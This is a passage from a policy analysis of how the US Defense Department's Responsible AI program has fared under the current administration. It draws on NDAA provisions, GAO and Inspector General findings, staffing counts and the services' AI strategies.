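Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act, in force since 18 December 2025, goes further by creating a cross-functional team, with members from different parts of the department, to assess AI models. The CDAO leads the team, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the team's main product as an assessment framework for the whole department. The team is due by June 2026 and the framework by June 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.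 DoD must then assess its major AI systems by 2028, and the team ends by 2030.

The framework has to cover testing procedures, security requirements and "compliance with ethical principles", as quoted by Lawfare, a legal-affairs site. This requirement protects Responsible AI as a function, and nothing in the Pathway has comparable legal force. But DoD writes the framework, so it will largely decide what counts as compliance. The team will also outlast the current administration by a year or two at most, unless Congress extends it.

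Three other provisions are less direct:

- Section 1535 creates an AI Futures Steering Committee to develop policies for adopting AI and to study its risks and likely development. It has to meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*. The duty to report makes it harder for the committee to lapse unnoticed.
- Section 6602 requires every part of the intelligence community to track the safety, fairness, lawfulness and trustworthiness of its AI systems, among other qualities. Several of the largest intelligence agencies belong to DoD, including the National Security Agency, so this covers some of the department's most sensitive AI.
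- Section 6603 tells the intelligence community to set testing standards, based on risk, for common uses of AI.

An advocate looking for something a Secretary can't cancel should probably start with sections 1533 and 6602. Neither section requires DoD to keep the Working Council, the component leads or the toolkit.

### The operational test office

Three older cases give some idea of how much such laws are worth. The clearest is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions before troops rely on them. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons, and the Senate voted 91 to 5 in favour. The law is strong by most standards. The director reports directly to the Secretary and to Congress, and a President who removes a director must explain why to both Houses. The law also requires that the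 director have enough staff and funding, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §139*, but it doesn't say how many people are enough.

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth issued a memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), that cut the office to 45 staff (30 civilian and 15 military), allowed no more than one senior executive, and ended contractor support within seven days. The office had 94 employees at the time, 82 of them civilians, according to The Washington Times (2025). GAO counted authorised posts, including empty ones, and found a steeper fall in civilian posts, from 126 to 30.

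The memo gives three reasons for the cut: an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", these functions slowed the delivery of good weapons to troops, and cutting them would save more than $300 million a year. Hegseth presented the change as support for "lethality, readiness, and efficiency". Trimming an old oversight office can be reasonable, and GAO found that the changes did streamline some of its processes. But members of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees complained in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) that by May 2026, a year after the cut, DoD still hadn't given any analysis to justify it.

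Hegseth distinguished the office's "non-statutory functions" from its "core statutory function", which he promised to keep. He didn't claim a power to abolish the office, but he treated its statutory duties as the limit of what it should do, while its supporters had treated them as a minimum. Any AI office with few statutory duties could be cut back in the same way.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cut left the office with less capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programs on its list. Staff who assess individual programs said they had been given more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. The list had shrunk from 265, but the staff shrank much faster, so the number of programs per authorised civilian post rose from about two to nearly six, by GAO's counts. The end of one support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

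Hegseth's cut also removed the senior civilian deputy directors. GAO, quoted in the U.S. Senate letter, found that these deputies had "provided for the continuity of operations across changes in Administrations and Directors". A safeguard needs people like this to survive a change of President, but the law that protected the director did not protect them.

By 31 July 2026 the office's unclassified annual reports had also disappeared from its website. The statute requires the director to report to Congress every year, and to provide an unclassified version if the main report is restricted. The committee members argue that Congress always meant the public to see the unclassified version, but the passage they quote is about giving it to Congress. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that DoD responded to criticism of the cuts by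 saying they will save money.

Congress responded in section 904 of the fiscal 2026 act by requiring the Secretary to request a budget large enough for the director to carry out the office's duties. The committee members say DoD isn't meeting this requirement. GAO reported in June 2026 that the office was analysing its workforce and workload after an inquiry from Congress. The statute gave Congress a way to object and demand information, but doing so took more than a year, and the posts were already gone by then.

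### The Defense Innovation Unit's reporting line

Congress tried to protect the Defense Innovation Unit's access to the Secretary of Defense. The unit had reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, an arrangement that senior officials reportedly felt "impeded its influence", according to the Congressional Research Service. Section 913 of the fiscal 2024 NDAA therefore required the unit's director to report to the Secretary "without intervening authority".

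Two years later, Hegseth put the same Under Secretary, Emil Michael, in charge of a "unified innovation ecosystem" that includes the unit. Michael is also DoD's chief technology officer (CTO). The Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026) gives him a group through which he can set the agenda, clear obstacles and make decisions. Slides by Glassman (2026) list the unit and the CDAO among six organisations "under the purview of the CTO".

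It is unclear whether the unit's director still answers directly to Hegseth. The director could do so even if someone else sets the priorities. Hicks's arrangement for the data officer was similar.

The same memo also supports a more favourable reading. It tells Michael to prepare for the unit to become a field activity, a more permanent kind of DoD organisation, and Hegseth has to certify this to Congress. According to the memo, the new status "locks in" what made the unit successful, including "durable authorities". West (2026), the unit's director, told the House Armed Services Committee that the new status enshrined the unit as a core element of the ecosystem. The unit may well end up with more money and influence than before, but if so, it will be because Hegseth and Michael like what it does. Congress wrote section 913 for when the Pentagon's leaders don't like the unit's work, and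 the section is still largely untested in that situation.

### The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence

The closest parallel to Responsible AI is DoD's program for reducing civilian deaths in its operations, which dates from the same period as the Pathway and closely resembles it. In August 2022 the department published an action plan with 133 actions, assigned many of them to its components and set up a steering committee to follow progress. Congress, however, put two parts of this program into law. One statute requires DoD to have and follow a policy on civilian casualties. Another, 10 U.S.C. 184, requires the Secretary to operate a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and lists nine purposes for it.

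The program was making progress until February 2025, when the acting Under Secretary for Policy and the Secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating the center or cutting it heavily. The Army also wanted to cancel the action plan and the DoD instruction that contains the policy. The statutes prevented them from doing all this on their own. Formally closing the center required approval from Congress (Stars and Stripes, 2025), and on 29 May DoD asked Congress to repeal 10 U.S.C. 184. A year later, Congress had not repealed it.

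The program collapsed anyway. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but that components had acted as though he had. The steering committee did not meet between December 2024 and September 2025. The Army stopped paying for a database that the center needed for three of its nine purposes. An official at one combatant command said it had shed most of its civilian harm staff by March 2025, and another said the command did not want to spend resources on a program that might change significantly. *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025) reports that the Army folded the center into its policy offices. One Army official called this streamlining, and another called it "strategic sidelining".

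The center had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine at the end of the year, according to The Intercept (2026). Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, by an advocate at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, later put the number at seven.

Officials have given less detailed reasons here than for the test office. *Stars and Stripes* connects the cuts to a wider effort to let commanders focus on "lethality". Elbridge Colby, the Under Secretary for Policy, told the inspector general that the center and the policy needed to reflect "current leadership's priorities and direction". He also argued that DoD was complying with the law because it had named a senior official for civilian harm and the center was still open with full-time staff. The inspector general disagreed on both points because the statutes also assign duties to the official and the center.

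This dispute shows why it helps to write tasks into a law. If 10 U.S.C. 184 had only required a center, Colby would have been right. Because it also specifies tasks, the inspector general could find that DoD might be failing its legal duties, and Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, could tell the Army Secretary, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." The Pathway is DoD's own plan, so if the Working Council stopped meeting, an auditor could report only that DoD was neglecting that plan.

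Funding also limits the work. Congress provided $11.6 million for it in fiscal 2026 although DoD had sought cuts, according to Just Security. DoD had earlier estimated that the full plan needed $72.8 million. It is unclear whether DoD has spent any of the $11.6 million on protecting civilians.

The statute had some effect. The steering committee, which had no statute behind it, stopped meeting, while the center kept a few staff and its legal mandate. The program also had support inside the military. Hegseth made the cuts over the unanimous objections of top commanders, according to ProPublica reporting that Fadel (2026) discusses in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*. By the end of August 2026, the Pentagon was considering bringing part of the program back. The commanders' support probably had more to do with this than the law did, but the center is easier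 to rebuild because Congress hasn't abolished it.

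## Checking whether the office still has people, access and authority

The Responsible AI Division has no statutory basis, and its health depends on how many people it employs, whether they can reach the officials who make decisions, and whether anyone has to listen to them. DoD does not regularly report on any of this, so outsiders have to piece it together from organisation charts, budget documents, memos, vacancy counts and meeting records, each of which can mislead when read alone.

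### The organisation chart of February 2025

CDAO's organisation chart of 13 February 2025, which DoD posted in its freedom of information reading room, shows a Responsible AI division, apparently under the Deputy CDAO for Policy alongside governance and international engagement. President Trump had taken office three and a half weeks earlier, so the new administration inherited the division and did not close it straight away.

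The chart also gives a rough idea of access. Whoever ran Responsible AI answered to the Deputy CDAO for Policy, who answered to the CDAO, who at that time answered to the Deputy Secretary. Suppose the division had learned that a service was about to field the target recogniser from the earlier example, despite its failure in snow. The division has no veto over a service's programs, so it would have had to convince at least two levels of management before the complaint reached the Deputy Secretary, who could stop the service.

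The division's box on the chart has no names or numbers, so the chart doesn't show whether three people work there or thirty.

### Departures and cuts in 2025

Senior people left the CDAO throughout the first months of 2025. In May, DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* reported the departures of the heads of mission analytics, acquisition and command-and-control work, and of the Defense Digital Service's director and her team. One official said the organisation was "clearly in crisis". Another replied that many of the changes matched people better to the office's functions. The CDAO didn't disclose how many staff had taken the government's offers to leave early.

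None of the posts named in that report belonged to Responsible AI. Most involved getting software into use, which the new leadership wanted more of.

Budget documents come out later than news reports but are harder to dispute. The February chart included a chief technology officer for the CDAO, a separate post from the department-wide one that Emil Michael holds. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’* reported that by July, officials had written in the fiscal 2026 budget materials that this post "no longer exists or manages resources". The directorate under it had received more than $340 million in fiscal 2024. A CDAO official said the change had "minimal mission impact" because the other directorates had their own technical staff, but wouldn't say where the people and money had gone. Much of the money may have moved to another budget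 line, so it would be wrong to call this a $340 million cut. The Responsible AI Division is probably too small to appear in these documents.

The heaviest losses on record were at Advana, the CDAO's main data platform, which DoD uses for everything from accounting to war planning. Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* reports that the cuts took two top architects and supporting staff, "nearly 60 percent of its workers". That percentage could refer to the whole CDAO, but the passage is about the effort to modernise Advana, and an anonymous official quoted in the article guessed a similar figure. The safer reading is that the modernisation effort lost more than half its people, and that nobody outside DoD knows the figure for the whole office.

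The same official said DoD had cut contract staff by 80 percent. Another person familiar with the matter attributed the reductions to normal contract changes. The upgrades fell behind schedule, and DoD put a planned ten-year, $15 billion contract for the work on hold. A defence official called claims of dysfunction "unfounded".

DoD as a whole lost about 10 percent of its civilian workforce in 2025 (Lyskawa 2026, *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts*). The law forbids Hegseth to reduce the planned civilian workforce without analysing the effects (Air Force Times, *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*), and GAO found that the department had no plan for reviewing those effects. Advana seems to have fared far worse than average, even though DoD's AI plans relied on it. Because the cuts were broad and badly planned, and also hurt things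 Hegseth wanted, it is hard to argue that anyone was singling out Responsible AI in the spring of 2025.

### A new boss, new leaders and a new name

Feinberg's memo of 14 August 2025 then gave the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering "authority, direction, and control" over the CDAO. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon's AI enterprise* reports that the Under Secretary's office had 60 days to write a new AI strategy. It had 120 days to recommend changes to the CDAO's charter and what should happen to Advana and the Maven Smart System, the command-and-control software that grew out of Project Maven. Feinberg wanted monthly progress reports and wrote that all actions "must accelerate, not impede" the fielding of AI. A defence official promised that the CDAO would carry out its statutory responsibilities without interruption.

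The 60 days ran out in mid-October, and DoD released its strategy on 12 January 2026, about three months late. By then the CDAO had lost another chief. Douglas Matty, who took over in April 2025, left in December, and Andrew Mapes filled in, according to DefenseScoop's *Cameron Stanley emerges as frontrunner to be next Pentagon CDAO*. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Names Cameron Stanley Next AI Chief* reports that Hegseth announced Stanley as the new chief on the day the strategy came out. Stanley had led Project Maven and then worked for Amazon's cloud business. He is the CDAO's fourth permanent chief since 2022, and neither of the two before him lasted a year. Some of this turnover predates the new administration, but the people running Responsible AI have repeatedly had to explain their work to a new boss.

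In January, Hegseth's restructuring also immediately disbanded the Defense Innovation Steering Group, the Defense Innovation Working Group and the CTO Council, according to MeriTalk. The Responsible AI Working Council was not among them.

No later public chart is as detailed as the one from February 2025, but the CDAO's website gave partial clues until the autumn of 2026. In September 2026, its leadership page listed nine officials, including Kaleb Redden, the Deputy CDAO for Policy, so the post above Responsible AI still existed and was filled. The page named no Responsible AI chief, but this means little because it listed only the top level and program directors. It is more worrying that no deputy's title mentioned assurance, the work of checking that a system does what it should. The February 2025 chart had included a Deputy CDAO for Acquisition and Assurance. That work may have moved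 to another deputy.

DoD renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026 (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). In September, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language. The new name doesn't change any existing rule, and the office's 2024 charter still uses the old name, so "CDAO" remains more useful for following the office's history.

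The redesigned website matters more than the new name. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the site lists only Stanley and Mapes, now the principal deputy. Pentagon spokespersons would not describe the current structure or confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, and an anonymous source suggested that several senior posts were vacant. If the office won't name the person in charge of its best-known program, it is unlikely to volunteer much about a small policy division. Searches of its job advertisements now need to include "SI" as well, because Trump's order also covers job titles.

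### Three of ten posts

The best evidence on staffing comes from GAO, whose auditors could ask officials directly. A 2023 resourcing memo authorised ten Responsible AI positions at the CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the CDAO had filled three, according to the passages of GAO's report in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) gives the same numbers. CDAO officials told GAO that the office was "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" while it restructured after the August 2025 move.

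The Responsible AI division has as many authorised positions as it did in 2023, but seven have been left empty. An authorised position is only permission to employ someone, so nobody had to sign anything to leave these unfilled, whereas Hegseth had to sign a memo to shrink the operational test office.

The division may have lost fewer than seven people, because the figures compare its posts in 2023 with its staff in 2026 and don't show how many people it had at its peak. If it never filled more than five posts, it lost two people. It had only an acting chief in 2024, so it may well have had gaps before the administration changed. The count of three people may also leave out some relevant work, since two other parts of the CDAO play significant roles in Responsible AI, according to GAO. The Policy Branch uses "sandboxes", joint efforts with other agencies, to test uses of AI against existing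 DoD policy and find gaps and safety problems. The Capabilities and Development Branch plans to collect lessons from Responsible AI tools and share them across the department.

Still, three people is a very small staff, one for every 126 uses of AI that DoD has reported. The components were always meant to do most of the work, but the three also have to maintain two toolkits, support the Working Council and follow up on a plan with 29 of its 64 tasks incomplete. The toolkits have had only light upkeep, which is about what one would expect with so few staff.

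The officials' explanation is more informative than the vacancy count. A hiring freeze or resignations might account for empty posts in 2025, when cuts affected everyone, but by the spring of 2026 the CDAO was growing again in other areas. That May, Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that faster contracting had let the office bring top engineers into its projects. At about the same time, the office expected to leave its Responsible AI vacancies open.

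One of GAO's two recommendations is that the CDAO address the division's workforce needs. DoD agreed in an email, which GAO summarises as "concurrence with both of our recommendations", but didn't publicly commit to a number of hires or a date. No newer public staff count has appeared since February 2026, so the division could have grown or shrunk since then.

### A council that stopped meeting

Meeting records are a good test of an office's influence, because busy people stop attending meetings they think don't matter. CDAO officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

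The gap began in late 2024, before the change of administration. Kathleen Hicks, who had created the council, was still Deputy Secretary, and Radha Plumb, appointed under President Biden, was running the CDAO. The lapse therefore can't be blamed only on Hegseth, since the council was weak enough to stop under the official who created it.

Officials blamed other priorities, including work on the GenAI Toolkit, which came out in December 2024. That explains the start of the gap fairly well, but not why the council didn't meet the following spring. The departures of early 2025 and the transition itself may have contributed. DoD's steering committee on civilian harm stopped meeting for almost exactly the same months, which suggests that committees across the department were waiting for new leaders and instructions. But the CDAO had a permanent chief again from April, and the council didn't meet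 for another four months.

Even by the officials' own account, the division had too few people to write a toolkit and hold a meeting at the same time, which would have been a problem under any president.

Officials from four components told GAO that during the months-long gap they ran into Responsible AI problems that "would have benefited from collaboration". Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating their work on the Pathway. The Air Force, which was setting up its own AI governance system, struggled to find out how other components had done it, information the council is meant to share.

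The council has met again since August 2025, but it still has no charter, and GAO warns that it "is at risk of lapsing again". GAO's other recommendation is to write a charter that sets out roles, responsibilities and a meeting schedule. Its main benefit would be to make a lapse visible, though it can't force anyone to attend. No document states how many meetings the council should have held in 2025, so nobody can say how many it missed.

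DoD's agreement to this is not very reassuring, because it had already promised the council a charter in 2022 and has a poor record on earlier AI recommendations. GAO had asked the CDAO for a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. DoD partly agreed and produced a plan in August 2024, but said it needed more money. By September 2025 it had sent GAO nothing further, according to GAO's public record of its recommendations. GAO now suggests that Congress consider ordering DoD to carry out GAO's older recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce. The public record makes promises like these easy to check, and the two new recommendations are worth checking there every few months.

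### Whether the August 2025 move was a demotion

The CDAO formally moved down a level, which the Congressional Research Service calls "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, thought intentions hardly mattered. When an organisation stops reporting directly to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary, he said, "the message to the force is loud and clear: This isn't a priority."

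Plumb, who had left the CDAO in January 2025, made a more detailed case with Michael Horowitz, another former Pentagon official. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) argue that putting AI under the research office signals to the military that the technology isn't ready for ordinary use. They also expect the CDAO's products and policies to get stuck in the normal administrative and budget process. They point out that under the old arrangement, a troubled effort to link command-and-control systems produced a basic working version in 18 months. Plumb was defending an arrangement she had run herself, but she also knew better than most people how much access to the Deputy Secretary had mattered.

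Feinberg described the new arrangement as "a powerful innovation engine". He argued that research, engineering and deployment would go faster under one official, with less duplication and clearer responsibility for the big platforms. Mapes gave the best defence of the move after nine months' experience of it. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), he said that the CDAO no longer had to run its own business office and could concentrate on delivery, and that the move had made AI "more prominent". Responsible AI could benefit too, because people who write rules about testing could learn a lot from working closely with the engineers who build and test the systems, and might then write more practical rules.

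The defenders' strongest evidence is in Stanley's testimony. GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models, had passed 1.2 million users by May 2026, and the CDAO had cut the time to award some contracts from years to as little as 45 days. The Maven Smart System had more than 50,000 users and had supported strikes on more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. Some of his figures look rough. He says in one place that the office's tools cut targeting times from days to seconds and in another from weeks to hours, though he may be describing different tasks. It is also hard to know how much of the growth came from the new reporting line and how much from Hegseth's enthusiasm, better commercial models and the war. Still, the department would not have reached these numbers if it thought AI "isn't a priority".

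The critics have a stronger case about the CDAO's leverage over the services. According to The Washington Times (2026), GAO found that the CDAO's new parent, the office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, has no power to certify the military departments' budgets. If the Army declines to pay for a Responsible AI lead, that office can't hold up the Army's budget in response. Feinberg could step in, but the CDAO now has to go through Michael to ask him.

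Both sides argued mainly about speed. The prediction that the move would slow AI adoption now looks wrong, but the evidence so far suggests the move was bad for Responsible AI. CDAO officials said they left posts empty because of the restructuring that followed the move. Stanley's testimony doesn't mention the Responsible AI program and uses the word "responsible" only once, to describe AI agents that do jobs such as searching the US Code and giving guidance on the law of armed conflict. However, the Working Council began meeting again in the same month as the move, and the Deputy CDAO for Policy was still in place a year later. Both facts support the move's defenders, though no public evidence connects the council's return to the new arrangement.

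The CDAO's authority has grown in one respect since the move. Hegseth's strategy put it in charge of "eliminating blockers", meaning policies and other barriers that hinder experiments with AI or its use in the field, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*. This is in tension with Responsible AI, which Stanley is also responsible for. For example, a rule that keeps a target recogniser out of snow until it passes its test is a safeguard to the division but a blocker to a commander who needs it this winter. The division's own task contains the same conflict, because CDAO officials told GAO that it was to build trust through rigorous testing and monitoring while also "streamlining policy/regulatory barriers". With three people and a chief whose main orders are to speed things up, the division would probably lose most arguments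 over such rules.

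## Checking whether programs follow the guidance

Three people can't inspect 378 uses of AI, so the components have to apply Responsible AI to most systems themselves. The best public evidence on whether they do is a survey GAO ran for its October 2026 report. The Senate requested the review in 2024, before the change of administration, in a report accompanying a defence bill.

### Ten systems in the summer of 2025

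GAO surveyed ten components, which Bot Mutiny lists: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one use of AI. The cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, software that carries out tasks of several steps by itself. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, which also gives most of the results:

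- Nine components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance, or had begun to.
- Seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities, to varying degrees.
- Four respondents said that no requirement for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets.
- Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not.
- Seven said the system's outputs would get continuous monitoring after fielding, and three didn't know.

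GAO's ten cases are less than 3 percent of the 378 that DoD had reported by February 2026, and CDAO officials thought the real total was probably higher. GAO warns that its results don't show how common any of these problems are across the department. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, finding the problem in four of them would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent (95% confidence interval).

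The survey shows that in mid-2025, five years after DoD adopted the principles and three years after it published the Pathway, people responsible for at least four AI systems couldn't point to a single requirement that matched the tenets. The components were reporting on themselves and had some reason to look good, so their unflattering answers are more credible than their flattering ones.

Those four answers may not mean that the programs lacked safeguards. The six tenets mostly describe how an organisation should behave, and it is hard to say what software requirement would match "Responsible AI Ecosystem". The team building the target recogniser could have a strict limit on false marks and still answer "none", because nobody had connected that limit with a tenet. But one of the tenets is about getting Responsible AI into formal requirements, and in these four cases it apparently hadn't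 worked. Testers test against requirements, and vendors sign contracts to meet them. If no requirement limits how often the software may mark civilian trucks, a tester who finds 44 wrong marks in snow has no basis for failing it.

The answers about risk are also ambiguous. Respondents spoke only for their own offices, so someone else may have done the work. A tool that sorts invoices may also have few operational risks to find, but for a target recogniser, "no risks identified" would mean nobody had really looked. The seven promises of monitoring are about future work, and the Defense Innovation Unit found that DoD buyers rarely set aside money for monitoring.

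Components did best on the question about oversight boards, which is the easiest to satisfy. A component can create a board by naming its members in a document, whereas a requirement for a particular system takes engineers, money and negotiation with the vendor. The questions measure different things, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the order is what one would expect if guidance reaches headquarters and then has less effect on individual systems.

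The survey's timing also limits what it can show about the new administration. It closed on 14 August 2025, the same day Feinberg moved the CDAO and five months before Hegseth's AI strategy came out. GAO kept its case summaries current to March 2026, but the survey answers mostly describe practices the new leadership inherited. For many of the systems, requirements were probably set, or left out, before January 2025. The survey is therefore more useful as a baseline than as an assessment of Hegseth's policy, and GAO could learn a lot by surveying the same ten components again in 2027.

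### Classified networks and closed models

Some components also described the obstacles they faced. The Marine Corps wrote in one response that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The RAI Toolkit is a public website, so a team can't enter secret footage, targets or error rates there. The team could copy the questions onto a classified network by hand, but it would also need permission to install any of the software in the catalogue. Much of DoD's most dangerous AI presumably runs on such networks, so the tools may be hardest to get for the systems whose mistakes would do the most harm.

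An Air Force response said that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. This bears directly on the "traceable" principle. If the Air Force buys its target recogniser and the vendor won't describe the training footage, the team can't fill in the data card. It can still test the software by running it on a thousand trucks in each setting, but it will test in snow only if somebody thinks to include it. With a vendor's list showing no snow in the training footage, the team would know to test for it.

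Neither problem looks especially hard to solve. The CDAO could put a copy of the toolkit on the classified networks, if it has the staff to maintain it. Contracts could require vendors to disclose more and offer the kind of confidentiality promise that persuaded DIU's reluctant vendor. The Air Force's problem may still get worse, because DoD increasingly relies on general-purpose commercial models. A single military customer has less influence over the documentation of those models than over that of custom software.

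### The 29 unfinished tasks

A second way to measure practice is to count how many of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort DoD has completed. According to CDAO records, 29 were unfinished in April 2026, so DoD had completed 35, or 55 percent, in just under four years.

That is slow, though better than one might expect from a plan that left components to find their own people and resources. Which tasks make up the 35 is less clear. The one kind GAO identifies is the components' appointment or hiring of Responsible AI leads, which CDAO officials said was among the first to be completed. Two others were very likely finished in 2023: the RAI Toolkit, a product of the Pathway, and the revision of Directive 3000.09 called for under line of effort 1.4.2.

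Officials can show that these three tasks are done by producing a name on a list, a website or a signed document. The unfinished tasks probably include more that require many offices to change how they work. Some may be unfinished only because they have no natural end, such as the requirement that component leads report to the CDAO every year.

A completed task may change little, for several reasons. One is that appointing a lead is only the first step. Suppose a service names as its Responsible AI lead a colonel who already has a full-time job. The task is complete as soon as the colonel is named, even if the colonel has only an hour a week for the role and never hears about the target recogniser.

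Some finished tasks may also need to be reopened. If the CDAO had marked line of effort 1.1.1, which covers fully staffing its Responsible AI office, as complete when it filled the last post, it would have had to reopen the task when people left. A total of finished tasks doesn't show whether that happened. Other tasks count as complete before anyone benefits, such as publishing a toolkit that a Marine Corps team can't open on the network where it needs it.

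The count can also understate progress. If a component has trained 90 percent of its testers, the task still counts as unfinished, even though the testers are much better prepared. The count also gives every line of effort equal weight, so appointing a lead counts as much as getting safety requirements into every new program. And a total for one date can't show whether work sped up or stalled after January 2025. Better figures from DoD would show the status of each task at the end of 2024 and now, with evidence for each completed one. Asking what each of just five programs changed because of the guidance might be even more informative.

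### Weaknesses from before 2025

Many of these problems predate the current administration. The clearest evidence is the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which was published nine days after the 2024 election and based on work that ended that June.

Deputy Secretary Hicks had ordered that the CDAO have a charter by 1 June 2022. Two years after the deadline, the charter was still a draft, as was an accompanying instruction on data and AI. Officials blamed the amount of coordination across the department and a shortage of people to publish policy. DoD issued the charter in November 2024, 29 months late. The inspector general also found more than 60 official documents that still assigned work to the four organisations that had merged into the CDAO in early 2022. The drafts would have incorporated or cancelled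 six of them. A program manager checking who was in charge of an AI matter could therefore find the name of an office that no longer existed, such as the JAIC.

Even senior offices were unsure which responsibilities were theirs. The CDAO was responsible for "digital infrastructure" and the Chief Information Officer for information systems, but the two offices disagreed about where one ended and the other began.

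The CDAO disputed the inspector general's finding that the department's 2023 AI adoption strategy still lacked an approved implementation plan. John Turner, then the acting deputy for policy, replied that the CDAO had already issued implementation guidance and was following it, and that the signed strategy gave it all the authority it needed. Turner also suggested that the department's "organizationally siloed structure" contributed to uneven AI adoption. The inspector general declined to add this cause for lack of evidence, though GAO's survey has since provided some evidence that silos affect oversight.

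The inspector general had also planned to examine how the CDAO bought and developed AI products, but set that aside to concentrate on the missing policy. The evaluation therefore found that the rules were late but did not determine whether anyone was following them.

The workforce problem is at least as old. In December 2023, GAO reported that DoD could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions needed AI skills, and made three recommendations. DoD promised to label AI jobs in its personnel systems by September 2026 and to finish assigning responsibility for this work by March 2027. As of September 2025, GAO listed two recommendations as open and the third, on making DoD's workforce plans consistent, as partly addressed. The recommendations were still open in May 2026. Until DoD labels these jobs, it can't say how many of its people could test a target recogniser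 or whether it has enough of them.

DoD has done better when a recommendation called for a document. After GAO recommended regular reviews of the AI strategy, the CDAO wrote guidance in March 2024 that included a yearly check on whether the strategy needed updating, and GAO accepted this as meeting the intent of its recommendation. The inspector general likewise closed the recommendation for an implementation plan once the CDAO sent the final version. Both decisions were fair, but a count of closed recommendations, like a count of the lines of effort, mostly measures how many documents DoD produced.

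In a separate review of how agencies buy AI, GAO found that the agencies it examined, including DoD, were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their purchases. The component leads' yearly reports under the Pathway should have helped. Those reports either aren't arriving or aren't reaching the people who buy AI.

Late policy, an uncounted workforce and a failure to share lessons would have hampered Responsible AI whoever won the 2024 election. Restoring the 2024 arrangements alone wouldn't fix these problems. The decision to leave seven of the division's ten posts empty during the restructuring is more recent, as is the direction the military services are taking in their own AI governance.

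### Responsible AI in the Air Force and Navy strategies

The Air Force and the Space Force share an AI strategy, which the Department of the Air Force (2026) cleared for publication on 17 April 2026. It does not use the term "Responsible AI" or mention the AI Ethical Principles. It cites Hegseth's January 2026 strategy and also the Biden administration's 2023 adoption strategy, which supported Responsible AI. It does not cite the 2020 memo or the Pathway.

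The Air Force has three guiding principles of its own, and every AI initiative must align with them. The first is to favour vendors whose models it can use for "any lawful purpose". The second is to develop AI quickly and in small steps, and the third is to have good data and secure systems with fallbacks. Parts of the old principles do survive elsewhere in the strategy, if one looks for them:

| Principle of 2020 | Closest passage in the Air Force strategy |
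|---|---|
| Responsible | Later guidance will set out who decides what, so that somebody stays accountable throughout a system's life |
| Equitable | The AI workforce should know the operational risks of unintended bias |
| Traceable | Training should let staff understand, monitor and evaluate AI |
| Reliable | Testers continuously assess capability, cyber resilience and safety |
| Governable | Systems have "robust fallback mechanisms", to keep the mission going |

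An engineer who followed the right-hand column would build a fairly good target recogniser, but the purpose has shifted towards military performance. The 2020 principles committed the Pentagon to minimising bias and letting people switch off a system that misbehaves. The 2026 strategy treats bias as an operational risk and calls for a fallback so that the mission can continue. For many failures, both purposes lead to the same fix. Software that mistakes civilian trucks for military ones, for example, endangers civilians and wastes missiles. The two purposes diverge when a failure hurts outsiders but has little effect on the Air Force.

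The strategy makes a bigger change to governance, moving the Air Force's Data and AI Board from "a posture of risk management to a mandate of aggressive barrier removal". Staff who run into a bureaucratic obstacle report it to a center of excellence, which can pass it up to the board and from there to Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board. The strategy describes no similar route for someone who thinks a system isn't safe enough. The change also shows a weakness in counting oversight bodies, as GAO's survey did. If the Air Force counted this board in 2025, it could count it again in 2027 even though its job has changed.

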